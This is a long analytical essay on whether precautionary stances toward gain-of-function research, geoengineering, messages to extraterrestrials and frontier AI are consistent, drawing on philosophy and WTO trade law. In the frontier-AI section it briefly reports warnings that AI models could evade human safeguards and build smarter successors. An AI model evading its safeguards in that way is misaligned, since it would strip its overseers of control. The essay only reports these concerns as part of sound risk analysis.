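# Consistency in Precaution: Gain-of-Function Research, Geoengineering, Messages to Extraterrestrials and Frontier AI

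## The four risks and the charge of inconsistency

Governments, scientists and campaigners often have to judge whether to stop, delay, limit or allow a new activity before anyone knows how dangerous it is. A view on this question is a precautionary stance. Most people hold several such stances, and critics compare them. A critic makes a charge of inconsistency by claiming that someone restrains one risk but tolerates another that is relevantly similar, and so must change one of the two stances. The charge matters most when an activity might do civilisation-scale harm. Some people think four activities could do so: gain-of-function research on pathogens, solar geoengineering, deliberate messages to extraterrestrials, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time.

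Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made such a charge in *Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks* (April 2023). Leading machine-learning researchers had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and a reporter had asked the White House press secretary about the prospect of human extinction. Piper had argued for years that sufficiently powerful AI might end civilisation, and she welcomed the attention. But she was mystified that research to make pathogens more powerful, which might also end civilisation, had largely met with "a big collective shrug". She added that this research ought to be easier to stop, because only a few laboratories do dangerous work on pathogens of pandemic potential, while anyone who wants to slow AI has to contend with many companies and a potentially enormous market.

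Piper wanted more alarm about pathogens, but a reader could accept her comparison and ask for less alarm about AI instead. Some critics soon argued roughly that. In May 2023 the heads of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." (reprinted in *AI 14: A Very Good Sentence*, 2023). *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, replied that a pandemic was still under way, that war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun, and it questioned whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. A charge of inconsistency can show that two stances fit badly together, but a further argument is needed to show which one should change.

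The American half of Piper's comparison is now out of date. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the work that officials consider most dangerous, because nobody should do it "in any circumstance". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. For AI used in biology, the same policy provides only for review, with an interagency group monitoring the field, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A critic could now reverse the charge of inconsistency, though biology is only one of people's worries about AI.

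### The four activities

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed experiments alter infectious agents so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026), researchers hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to have vaccines and other countermeasures ready for an outbreak. The fear is that an altered pathogen will escape or that somebody will release it. Ashish Jha, who once coordinated the White House response to Covid-19, told Axios that he worries less about a state choosing to use a biological weapon than about "an accidental release from a deliberate program" (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026).

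Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, the risk analyst Seth Baum (2014) describes it as relatively feasible, effective and affordable, and it could spare people many of the harms of global warming. It would also change regional rainfall, and it would do nothing about ocean acidification. Baum worries most about a sudden stop. The particles leave the stratosphere within about five or ten years, so if a war or a pandemic interrupted the injections, temperatures would quickly rise again, harming people already suffering from the war or pandemic.

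METI, or messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations, whereas SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, involves only listening for them. In 1974 the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a message, designed by the astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues, to a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Some people expect contact to bring scientific knowledge, cultural exchange or even solutions to humanity's problems, while others expect enslavement or death. There is no past encounter to learn from, and a reply from the cluster could not arrive for about 50,000 years.

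The hopes for frontier AI are the largest and most commercial of the four. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could "cure most major diseases" and "greatly accelerate economic growth". *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) quotes these words and likens the accompanying warnings to older ones about gain-of-function experiments. The dangers Amodei lists range from cyberattacks and economic disruption to models that build smarter models and evade human safeguards. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

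### The parts of a precautionary principle

People who want restraint in cases like these often appeal to a precautionary principle. The many versions of this principle all hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, is stronger because it calls for precautionary measures outright and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

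In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel finds three elements in every application of the precautionary principle, which he calls a "tripod". The harm condition sets how bad the possible effect has to be. The knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be that the activity would cause it. The recommended precaution may be a ban, a postponement, a substitute or merely further study. Together they form a rule that if the harm is grave enough and the evidence good enough, the precaution should be taken. Versions of the principle differ because Steel treats all three elements as adjustable, and a small adjustment can reverse a verdict.

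One of Steel's sample versions of the precautionary principle bans any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. It would rule out repeating the Arecibo message, since a hostile reply is possible and its effects could be permanent. If the knowledge condition required some scientific evidence of harm rather than a bare possibility, the message would be allowed, because nobody has evidence of any extraterrestrial civilisation, hostile or not. The message would also be allowed if the knowledge condition stayed at bare possibility but the harm condition covered only people now alive, provided the target was as remote as Arecibo's. Another option is to keep both original conditions but replace the ban with a delay until people understand the risks better. Baum notes that there is an argument, though a controversial one, for delaying high-power transmissions in this way.

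Two people can both invoke precaution, reason without error and still disagree about METI. One person can just as easily apply a strict version of precaution to pathogens and a lax one to AI without noticing.

Holding to a single version does not remove the difficulty, because its terms may be vague. In a review of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson complains that harm conditions rest on fuzzy words such as "catastrophe". Steel counts climate change as potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. He denies that a carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, given an estimated cost of 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, and how to compare the two. He has a point, and it matters here because someone who wants to treat two risks differently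 can often do so by defining the word broadly for one and narrowly for the other.

A precaution can also cause harm. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that prohibition means "taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". If a ban on gain-of-function work could leave a country without a vaccine it needed, and the losses could be irreversible, then the strict version of the precautionary principle in the METI example also counts against the ban. Steel therefore requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it.

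### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

In everyday speech a risk is any chance of harm, but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision is made under risk when the person deciding knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. It is made under uncertainty when the outcomes are known but meaningful, precise probabilities are not available, and under ignorance when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A bet on a fair die is a case of risk. METI is at best a case of uncertainty, and arguably one of ignorance, since there is little reason to think anyone has listed everything an unknown civilisation might do.

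Where probabilities exist, the standard tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Baum supplies an example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is intelligent across a wide range of domains. Suppose that launching such a system amounts to tossing a fair coin: on heads the human population doubles and people live as well as before, on tails everyone dies. Take the present population as 8 billion and, crudely, let value be the number of people alive. Then the expected value of launching is

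(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 16 billion) = 8 billion,

exactly what humanity has without the launch. At a 51% chance of success the sum comes to 8.16 billion, and a strict follower of expected value would launch. Baum asks whether humanity really would want to, and what to think if success multiplied the population by ten or by a thousand. With a factor of a thousand, a 0.2% chance of success already yields 16 billion, so the same reasoner would accept a 99.8% chance of killing everyone. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust the rule, or at least to distrust a headcount as the measure of value.

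The other weakness is that the inputs are uncertain. Honigsbaum reports that experts put the probability of AI exterminating and replacing humanity between 1% and 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that success would raise the population from 8 billion to 12 billion. A 1% chance of extinction gives an expected population of 11.88 billion, which favours launching. A 50% chance gives 6 billion, which favours holding back. Two people who share the rule and agree about the stakes could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each using a probability within the range of expert opinion.

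Refraining does not always leave things as they are, either. In another of Baum's examples, the system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from some other cause. Launching the system therefore gives humanity better odds of survival.

### Baum's great downside dilemma

These examples belong to a wider comparison. Baum defines a "great downside dilemma" as a choice about whether human civilisation should take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out, but would otherwise cause a catastrophe that civilisation might not survive. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. He guesses that most readers would refuse, but that someone poor and chronically ill, with few years left, might reasonably reconsider. Both players face the same odds, but the second has a worse life to return to after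 refusing.

The earliest case Baum describes is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, yet they closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and neither it nor any of the more than 2,000 detonations since has ignited the atmosphere. Baum asks the same question about METI, stratospheric geoengineering and AGI. He does not include gain-of-function research, but anyone who agrees with Piper that it might end civilisation has a reason to add it. This holds even if better defences against disease are a smaller benefit than his definition requires.

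He answers that it depends on the details, and he reaches different conclusions in different cases. He judged that the transmissions of one METI project, Lone Signal, posed no significant risk, because its transmitter at the time was no stronger than the background leakage from radio and television. (He discloses that Lone Signal helped pay for the analysis.) On geoengineering, he thought in 2014 that no good answer yet existed, that the decision could wait and that research should proceed in the meantime. On AGI, he allowed that a sufficiently desperate humanity might be right to take the gamble.

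Baum is less even-handed about which details count than this suggests. He thinks it quite plausible that civilisation could endure the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse if geoengineering abruptly stopped. In that case, he argues, abstaining from geoengineering may be best, however painful the warming and however unlikely the stop. Probability matters a great deal in his AGI examples but hardly at all here, where his argument rests on the fact that only one of the two paths could end civilisation. The same reasoning would seem to condemn the 1945 nuclear test, since the war was nearly won and the physicists could not wholly exclude the end of life on Earth. Baum does not draw that conclusion, which shows how hard it is to apply the same considerations to each case, even for someone who sets out to compare them.

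If the details of each case decide how it should be treated, then treating two dangerous activities differently is a fault only when no relevant difference separates them. It is hard to say which differences in treatment need a reason and what counts as one. The philosopher David Resnik, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, includes consistent application among the marks of a reasonable precaution, but that only restates the demand for consistency. A difference in the likelihood of disaster is plainly a reason to treat two activities differently. Piper attributed the gap she saw to chance, including who held office when Covid-19 began and which messages caught the public's attention. That may well be how the gap arose, but it isn't a reason to keep it. Her remark about the small number of laboratories is harder to place, because the number affects how hard it would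 be to stop the experiments but not how dangerous they are.

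## What it means for precautionary stances to be consistent

Critics who call a set of precautions inconsistent can mean at least five different things. These complaints require different remedies, so it helps to separate them before asking whether any is fair.

### Five senses of consistency

A precautionary principle may rule out the same precaution that people use it to justify. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments closed schools as a precaution against spreading the virus. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) recounts a critique by Sarah Lewis and colleagues, who argued that closures exposed children to lost learning, isolation, abuse and a shorter life expectancy, and that precaution therefore required open schools. If the harms on both sides are grave enough to trigger the same principle, it both requires closing schools and forbids it. Steel wants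 every version of the principle to avoid this fault.

People may also treat similar risks differently. A law that protects fish from painful slaughter but lets cooks boil lobsters alive needs a justification for the difference. Birch, whose book is about precautions for beings that might be able to feel, thinks such differences should rest on evidence about the animals and not on prejudice.

Another complaint is that a new measure breaks with precedent. Suppose a regulator long ago restricted a well-studied pesticide to greenhouses and must now decide whether to approve a poorly understood relative of it. Following precedent would mean imposing roughly the same restriction, because the old decision stays fixed and the new one has to fit it. If the regulator only had to treat like risks alike, it could also reopen the old decision and set a different rule for both pesticides.

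Measures in force at the same time may work against each other. In the summer of 2020, the British government's "Eat Out to Help Out" scheme encouraged people to return to indoor restaurants while officials prepared for a second wave of infections. By September infections were soaring, and the government's scientific advisers asked for "a consistent package of measures". A government can reasonably want both busy restaurants and few infections, but paying for the kind of contact it expected to have to restrict soon looks wrong.

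Finally, people may not act on the stance they state. A virologist might sign a call for a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments and carry on with her own. This inconsistency may make the public trust her less, but it is not evidence about how dangerous the experiments are, and her stance may still be correct.

### The charge of inconsistency, premise by premise

When critics make a charge of inconsistency about catastrophic risks, they usually mean that someone treats like risks differently. Written out in full, the argument runs:

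1. You restrain A.
2. You allow B.
3. A and B are alike in every relevant respect.
4. Activities that are alike in every relevant respect call for the same treatment.
5. So you must change your stance on A or your stance on B.

The "you" in the first two premises must refer to the same person or institution. Piper's complaint about a "collective shrug" concerned the public at large, and a public can be alarmed by AI and calm about pathogens without any member holding both attitudes, so each member may be consistent. The charge of inconsistency applies better to a government, because it issues both policies in its own name.

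"Allow" is ambiguous too. Someone may allow B because they have considered it and find the risk acceptable, or because they have not yet considered it. Only the first case involves two judgements that might clash, because in the second they have made no judgement about B.

The third premise is very demanding because it requires the cases to be alike in everything that bears on how to treat them. Gain-of-function research and frontier AI might each kill an enormous number of people, but that is only one similarity. Critics seldom state the fourth premise, presumably because it sounds too obvious, but philosophers have argued about it a good deal.

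Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion leaves open which stance should change. Let R(A) stand for "we ought to restrain A" and R(B) for "we ought to restrain B". The third and fourth premises together give only

R(A) if and only if R(B).

If restricting activity A commits us to restricting activity B, a critic who supports restricting A can validly conclude that B should be restricted, and a critic who opposes restricting B can validly conclude that A should not be. American policy, for example, bans funding for the most dangerous pathogen experiments but provides only for review of AI in biology. A campaigner could cite the pathogen ban as a reason to restrict AI, and a virologist who wants the funding back could cite the lenience towards AI as a reason to lift the ban. They would agree on every fact about how alike the two activities are. A third person could use the same comparison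 to argue for moderate limits on both.

They differ in the premise each adds, and that premise needs evidence about A or B on its own. Fanselow, in a dissertation on moral intuitions, finds the same gap in reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. When the two conflict, a person using the method must revise one or the other, but the method doesn't determine which. A sensible rule of thumb is to give up whichever judgement has weaker support apart from the comparison. People who publicly accuse an opponent of inconsistency usually already know which judgement they want the opponent to give up.

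### The case for treating like cases alike

Most moral philosophers accept that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If two experiments used the same virus, the same air filters and equally careful staff, and matched in every other non-moral detail, it could not be permissible to run one and wrong to run the other.

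Critics cannot show that stances are inconsistent by appealing to supervenience alone, because any two real activities differ in some detail and the doctrine sets no limit on how small or odd that difference may be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on all sides generally agree that the huge generalisations supervenience guarantees do not count as moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant information and explain nothing.

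The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) offered a stronger reason, which is that moral judgements are universalizable. Anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must judge the same of everyone in a relevantly similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives his example of three people, here called Ann, Ben and Carl. Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Ben merely decides to put Ann in prison, there may be no argument to make against him. If he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which Carl ought to imprison him, and he is unlikely to accept that. The argument is supposed to work even if Ben owes nothing, because the principle would still apply to him if he were ever in Ann's position.

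Hare holds that the mere fact that one party is me and the other is you cannot be a relevant difference. A government therefore cannot defend its own pathogen laboratories and condemn a rival's just because the first are its own. It could cite better air filters, since any laboratory might have them. If the filters were only a pretext, Hare's test might expose it, because the government would also have to accept a foreign laboratory with the same filters just across the border.

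Hare also distinguished universal principles from general ones, which people often confuse. A principle is universal if it refers to no particular individual, and general if it covers a wide class of acts. "Always tell the truth" is more general than "always give true evidence on oath", but both are universal. Consistency in Hare's sense requires only universality. Someone can therefore hold a rule about which experiments to permit, with many conditions about containment and transmissibility, and still be consistent so long as the rule names nobody. Critics who treat every qualification as an evasion are asking for generality, which they need to defend separately.

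Universalizability leaves a great deal open, as Hare recognised when he discussed the "fanatic", a creditor so convinced that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison himself. In 1963 Hare allowed that such a person escapes the argument. He later tried to answer the fanatic by counting ideals as preferences, which people must weigh impartially against everyone else's. That made him a kind of utilitarian, and many readers doubted that using the word "ought" commits anyone to a whole ethical theory. Without this later addition, a person who would ban every risky activity, including their own, passes Hare's test, as does a person who would ban none.

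### The particularist objection

Jonathan Dancy thinks the demand for consistency usually comes with a false picture of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

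Precaution also seems to contain examples of features that count against one action but in favor of another. Permanence counts heavily against releasing a new pathogen, but it is much of the point of eradicating a disease. On Dancy's view, it is therefore a mistake to infer that a feature must matter in one case because it mattered in another. One may conclude only that it might well matter, and then check whether it does. This threatens the usual way of charging someone with inconsistency, in which the critic lists the features that two cases share and infers that they must weigh equally in both.

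Defenders of principles have a good reply, which is that reasons can vary from case to case and still follow a rule. For example, permanence makes a bad effect worse and a good effect better. Stated that way, the rule covers both cases. Dancy would answer that nothing guarantees such a rule in every case, and that philosophers who keep adding conditions to save a principle make it too cumbersome to explain anything. Both points seem right. Listing shared features is a start, but the critic still has to show that each one works the same way in both cases.

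Dancy also denies that rationality holds moral judgements to a higher standard of consistency than ordinary beliefs, which are consistent if they could all be true together. By that standard, "restrain A" and "allow B" are consistent unless A and B are alike in every relevant respect. Generalists and particularists agree that some relevant difference must exist whenever it is right to judge two cases differently, but they may disagree about what the person judging has to produce. A generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist might demand only a reason. Some philosophers would not require even a reason, and would let a person stand by both judgements without any idea what the difference is.

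The most lenient of these standards may be acceptable for someone thinking alone, since people sometimes notice that two cases differ before they can say how. But it is useless for settling public disputes, because a laboratory, a ministry or a company could answer every charge of inconsistency by saying that the cases differ in some way it can't yet explain.

The old worry about special pleading is that every pair of cases differs somehow, so people with an interest in the outcome will find the difference they need. Dancy grants the danger, but thinks the only remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. His critics find this unrealistic. They reply that people can adopt and announce a principle before they know whom it will inconvenience, which makes it harder to slip in exceptions later. Particularists answer that principles make people inflexible. Dancy describes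 someone who refuses to make the decision the facts plainly require because it is inconsistent with an earlier one.

Research comparing fixed rules with expert judgement, including a review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, suggests that the rules do better more often than not, which is a reason to doubt case-by-case judgement. But these comparisons depend on outcomes that researchers can check, and there is no record of civilisation-scale catastrophes for testing a rule about gain-of-function research or METI. The argument from self-interest seems stronger here. A company that wants to release a model, or a scientist who wants to run an experiment, is badly placed to judge whether their own case is special, so it is reasonable to ask them to justify an exception with a difference that they would also accept from a competitor.

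### Two requirements in European policy

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to use the principle. It lists five general requirements for risk-management measures: proportionality, non-discrimination, consistency, an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review as the science develops. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, also lists non-discrimination and consistency separately.

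Non-discrimination means that officials may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, unless they have objective grounds. The Commission adds that they may not use a product's geographical origin or method of production as an arbitrary excuse for different treatment. Much of this is about trade, since the Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Because the principle also restricts treating different situations alike, a government cannot always answer a charge of inconsistency by forbidding everything. The Commission does not say what makes two situations comparable, and in a dispute the courts would have to decide.

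The Commission uses "consistency" to mean that precautionary measures should fit with earlier ones. When missing data make it impossible to characterise a risk, the measures should be "comparable in nature and scope" with those already taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete.

A measure can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example bans two poorly understood pesticides, one imported and one made domestically, and so treats the two producers equally. If the data on the well-studied relative are complete, and restricting it to greenhouses was enough to control the danger, the bans are still inconsistent with precedent. The Commission's benchmark is sensible for pesticides and food additives, which have many well-studied relatives. It is little help with METI, which has no equivalent area with complete data.

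### Birch's four tests

Birch thinks the Commission gives the past too much authority. His own account of consistency is part of a procedure for deciding whether a precaution is proportionate. In this procedure, a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens hears from experts and applies four tests to each option. The experts supply the facts, and the citizens make the value judgements.

A response is permissible in principle if it could ever be acceptable given the panel's shared values. This excludes anything that violates an absolute human right, such as the right not to be tortured, and a panel might also reject compulsory vaccination on this ground. An adequate response reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible option can do that, reduces it as far as any of them would. A response is reasonably necessary if it imposes no burdens beyond those adequacy requires.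 Birch's example is the European Union's 2018 ban on three neonicotinoid pesticides credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Officials could have banned all synthetic pesticides, but thought this excessive for the threat they had identified. Birch does not insist that they chose the right scope for the ban.

The panel tests a proposed response for consistency by comparing it with how people handle other risks, including any new risk the response would create. Experts report which risks are comparable and how officials have managed them. If the proposal doesn't fit past practice, that alone doesn't settle which should change, so Birch's procedure has the citizens decide whether to depart from past practice or reconsider the proposal.

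Birch makes consistency part of proportionality, whereas the Commission lists the two separately. Oddly, this could make a ban count as disproportionate because the same government was careless about something else, even if the ban is effective and no more burdensome than necessary. Birch avoids this by letting the panel keep the ban and break with the careless precedent. His test is best understood as requiring an explanation for treating the two cases differently.

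He objects that precedent introduces a "conservative bias" into decisions, which does the most harm when the evidence is changing fast. Sometimes it is right to break with precedent. He therefore proposes only that someone should tell the panel when its view departs from precedent, and that the panel should then discuss whether it has good reasons, such as new evidence or considerations that earlier decision-makers missed.

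Birch and the Commission differ less than his criticism suggests, because the Commission also requires officials to review measures as the science develops. But that review depends on new scientific findings, while Birch would also let a panel correct an old decision that overlooked something everybody could have known at the time. Neither reason for revision clearly applies to a panel that has the same evidence and arguments as its predecessor but is more afraid of the worst outcome. In a 2026 commentary on the book, Tomasz Żuradzki asks Birch to distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion and the different policies they lead to. Until he does, it is uncertain whether a society could justify breaking with precedent because its appetite for risk had changed.

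The British decisions about schools show how the weaker demand works. In the November 2020 lockdown, the government kept schools open to limit the harm to children. In January 2021 it closed them, as the Alpha variant was spreading rapidly. The closure broke with precedent, but the new variant was a plausible reason for it. Birch advises looking first for a response that is proportionate to both dangers. If there is none, people have to judge which danger is worse, and they cannot settle that by appealing to consistency.

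A concern for consistency can also mislead. Early in the pandemic, the British government's advisers feared that if the country eliminated the virus, a huge wave would follow as soon as it lifted the measures. The fear was reasonable, since a precaution should not create a threat serious enough to warrant undoing it. But the advisers took it as a reason not to attempt aggressive suppression, and Birch considers this almost certainly an overreaction. They had not yet properly measured the harm from their own strategy, and they changed their advice after modelling its effect on hospital admissions.

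### A value in itself or a sign of error

It is a further question whether inconsistency is bad in itself. Suppose two activities are equally dangerous, and each, if allowed, has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that bans one and allows the other runs a 1% risk. It could become consistent by allowing both, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%.

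It could also become consistent by banning both, which would remove the risk. If consistency were valuable in itself, allowing both would be better than the original policy in at least one respect. It is hard to see what that respect could be if the only gain is that the two policies match.

Consistency in how a government treats people seems to matter in itself, as a form of fairness that is not owed to pathogens or radio signals. If the government stops a scientist's experiments but lets a colleague's equally dangerous ones continue, she has a complaint, even if stopping hers was right. The complaint entitles her to an explanation but not to resume her work, because the colleague's freedom does not make that work safe.

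Consistency is also useful because it lets others plan. The Government of Canada's *A Framework for the Application of Precaution in Science-based Decision Making about Risk* lists predictability, credibility and consistency among its aims. The philosopher Brad Hooker makes a similar case for moral principles in general, arguing that people cooperate more easily when they can tell what others will do. Dancy replies that people with good judgment are predictable without principles. That may be true among people who know one another well, but a laboratory planning five years of work needs some idea of what a future official will permit.

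Inconsistency can also be a sign of faulty reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that people's judgements about hypothetical cases change with the order in which the cases are presented, and that Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found the same in professional philosophers. The order doesn't affect whether an act is right, so judgements that depend on it are unreliable. Precautions may be unreliable in a similar way if, as Piper suspected, they reflect which danger happened to catch the public's attention.

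An inconsistency between two judgements casts doubt on both but does not show which is wrong. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2020) observes that most ethicists who reason from cases are not very explicit about how they resolve such conflicts. Consistent judgements can also be wrong. Someone who underrates every danger that has no precedent may treat gain-of-function research, geoengineering, METI and frontier AI in the same way and be wrong about all four.

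## When two risks are alike enough to compare

A critic who alleges inconsistency has to show that two risks are alike in every respect that bears on how to treat them. Trade lawyers have had to argue this before tribunals. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health has let each member country decide how much protection it wants. Article 5.5 of the agreement limits how unevenly a country may use that freedom. It is a treaty obligation that other governments can enforce, unlike the European Commission's call for consistency with earlier precautions, which stated the Commission's own policy.

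The disputes concern beef, fish and fruit rather than threats to civilisation, but they are useful because the tribunals had to decide which differences between two dangers justify treating them differently. The tribunals also had scientific experts to tell them when a claimed difference was false.

### The test in Article 5.5

The treaty text, which appears in FAO's *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, tells countries to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" in the levels of protection they choose in different situations, if these result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The tribunals turned this into a test with three steps:

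1. The country has chosen different levels of protection in situations that are comparable.
2. The difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. The difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

A complaint succeeds only if all three hold.

A level of protection is the amount of risk a government is prepared to accept, and it is easily confused with the measure meant to achieve it. In a dispute over Australian salmon imports, the WTO's Appellate Body said that the level is an objective and the measure is an instrument. A government that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of importing a disease might have to ban one product and only inspect another, and it would still be consistent. People who compare precautions usually compare the measures because those are visible.

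The tribunals required little similarity at the first step. In a dispute over beef hormones, the panel considered two situations comparable if they involved the same substance or the same harm to health. In the salmon case, a single shared fish disease was enough. By that standard, gain-of-function research and frontier AI are comparable because either might kill an enormous number of people. But comparability is only the first step, and most of the argument is about whether the difference in treatment is justified.

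The third step is specific to trade law, where the main aim is to catch protectionism. In the hormones appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body called an unjustifiable difference a "warning" signal that a health measure might really be a trade barrier. It also said that countries have no legal duty to be consistent, because governments set their levels of protection piecemeal as new risks turn up. WTO staff went further a few months later, writing in a guide that governments "have to be consistent in their decisions on what is safe food" (reprinted in Weiler, Cho and colleagues, *International and Regional Trade Law*, 2017). The Appellate Body's position is more realistic, and it fits the view that inconsistency is better treated as evidence of a mistake than as a mistake in itself.

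### Hormones in beef and in eggs

Europe had banned the sale of beef from cattle given growth hormones because it feared that residues in the meat might cause cancer. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones widely, brought a case against the ban. They argued, among other things, that Europe allowed no residue from growth hormones but set no limit on hormones that occur naturally in food.

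The legal scholar Alan Sykes reports in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade* that the panel found 1,750 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of oestrogen in 50 to 60 grams of egg, roughly one egg, and an average of 11.4 nanograms in 500 grams of beef from a treated steer. The egg therefore held about 150 times as much oestrogen as the beef, and more than a thousand times as much per gram.

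The panel that first heard the case concluded in 1997 that the difference in treatment was arbitrary. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in January 1998. The WTO's judges thought the comparison was absurd, because banning foods with natural hormones, or limiting the hormones in them, would take a "comprehensive and massive governmental intervention" in nature and in people's ordinary lives. They reasoned that Europe could remove added hormones by telling farmers to stop adding them, while nobody could remove the natural ones without drastically changing what people eat. They did not say that eggs were safer than beef.

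In a footnote, the judges also doubted whether Europe had chosen any level of protection for natural hormones, since it had taken no action. The same doubt arises whenever a critic says that someone "allows" a risk they may never have considered.

Europe also let farmers use the same hormones to treat sick animals and to manage breeding. The Appellate Body accepted that difference too. Vets supervised the treatment, which was occasional and mostly involved animals not due for slaughter soon, so much less of the hormone would reach consumers.

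Europe did worse over carbadox, a known carcinogen that farmers mixed into piglets' feed to make them grow faster. Europe had banned the hormones but set no limit on carbadox residues, and the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this difference was unjustifiable. It still found no violation of Article 5.5, because it saw no disguised trade barrier. The hormone ban applied to European farmers too, and the record contained evidence of real public anxiety about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs.

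The ban was still struck down because Europe had no risk assessment showing that residues in meat from treated cattle were dangerous, a reason unrelated to eggs or piglets. Europe then paid for 17 studies and in 2003 renewed the ban, permanently for one hormone and provisionally for five others. In *Continued suspense*, Hoekman and Trachtman (2010) conclude from the later litigation that the agreement exists mainly to restrain discrimination and lets countries be as strict as they like, provided their rules have some scientific basis.

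### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to keep foreign fish diseases out of its waters. Canada complained that Australia admitted frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish without restriction. This time the charge of inconsistency succeeded at every step, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 1998.

This case differed from the hormones case partly in how the tolerated products got into the water. Bait goes straight in, and live ornamental fish can end up there, whereas people eat salmon. The panel found that the tolerated imports were, if anything, riskier than the salmon, and it could do so without knowing how likely any of the diseases was to arrive. A comparison can sometimes be reliable even when both estimates are uncertain, provided the same unknown affects both.

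Australia also could not say, as Europe could about eggs, that controlling the risk it tolerated would disrupt ordinary life. Other evidence pointed to protectionism. A 1995 draft report by Australian officials had recommended letting salmon in under certain conditions, but the final 1996 version kept the ban. The panel suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry. Australia also did little to control the movement of fish between its own fisheries, even though some had diseases that others did not. The WTO's judges counted this last point as evidence but gave it little weight.

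Australia could have met the consistency requirement by restricting bait and ornamental fish too. But the salmon ban itself was flawed because, like Europe's hormone ban, it lacked a proper risk assessment.

### Why equal harm does not call for equal rules

Sykes thinks the salmon ruling was right but the comparison with bait was unnecessary. The ban was unjustified if nobody could show that imported salmon endangered Australian waters, whatever the rules on bait, and lax rules on bait would not have made dangerous salmon safe. He argues more generally that regulators may have good reason to treat two equal harms differently, because reducing one may cost far more than reducing the other.

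His condition is a familiar one in economics. Suppose each kilogram of some food does a certain amount of harm, measured in money, and producers can spend money to reduce it. They should spend one more cent only if it removes more than one cent's worth of harm. If h(x) is the harm that remains after spending x, the condition for going on is

−h′(x) > 1,

where −h′(x) is the harm that the next unit of spending removes.

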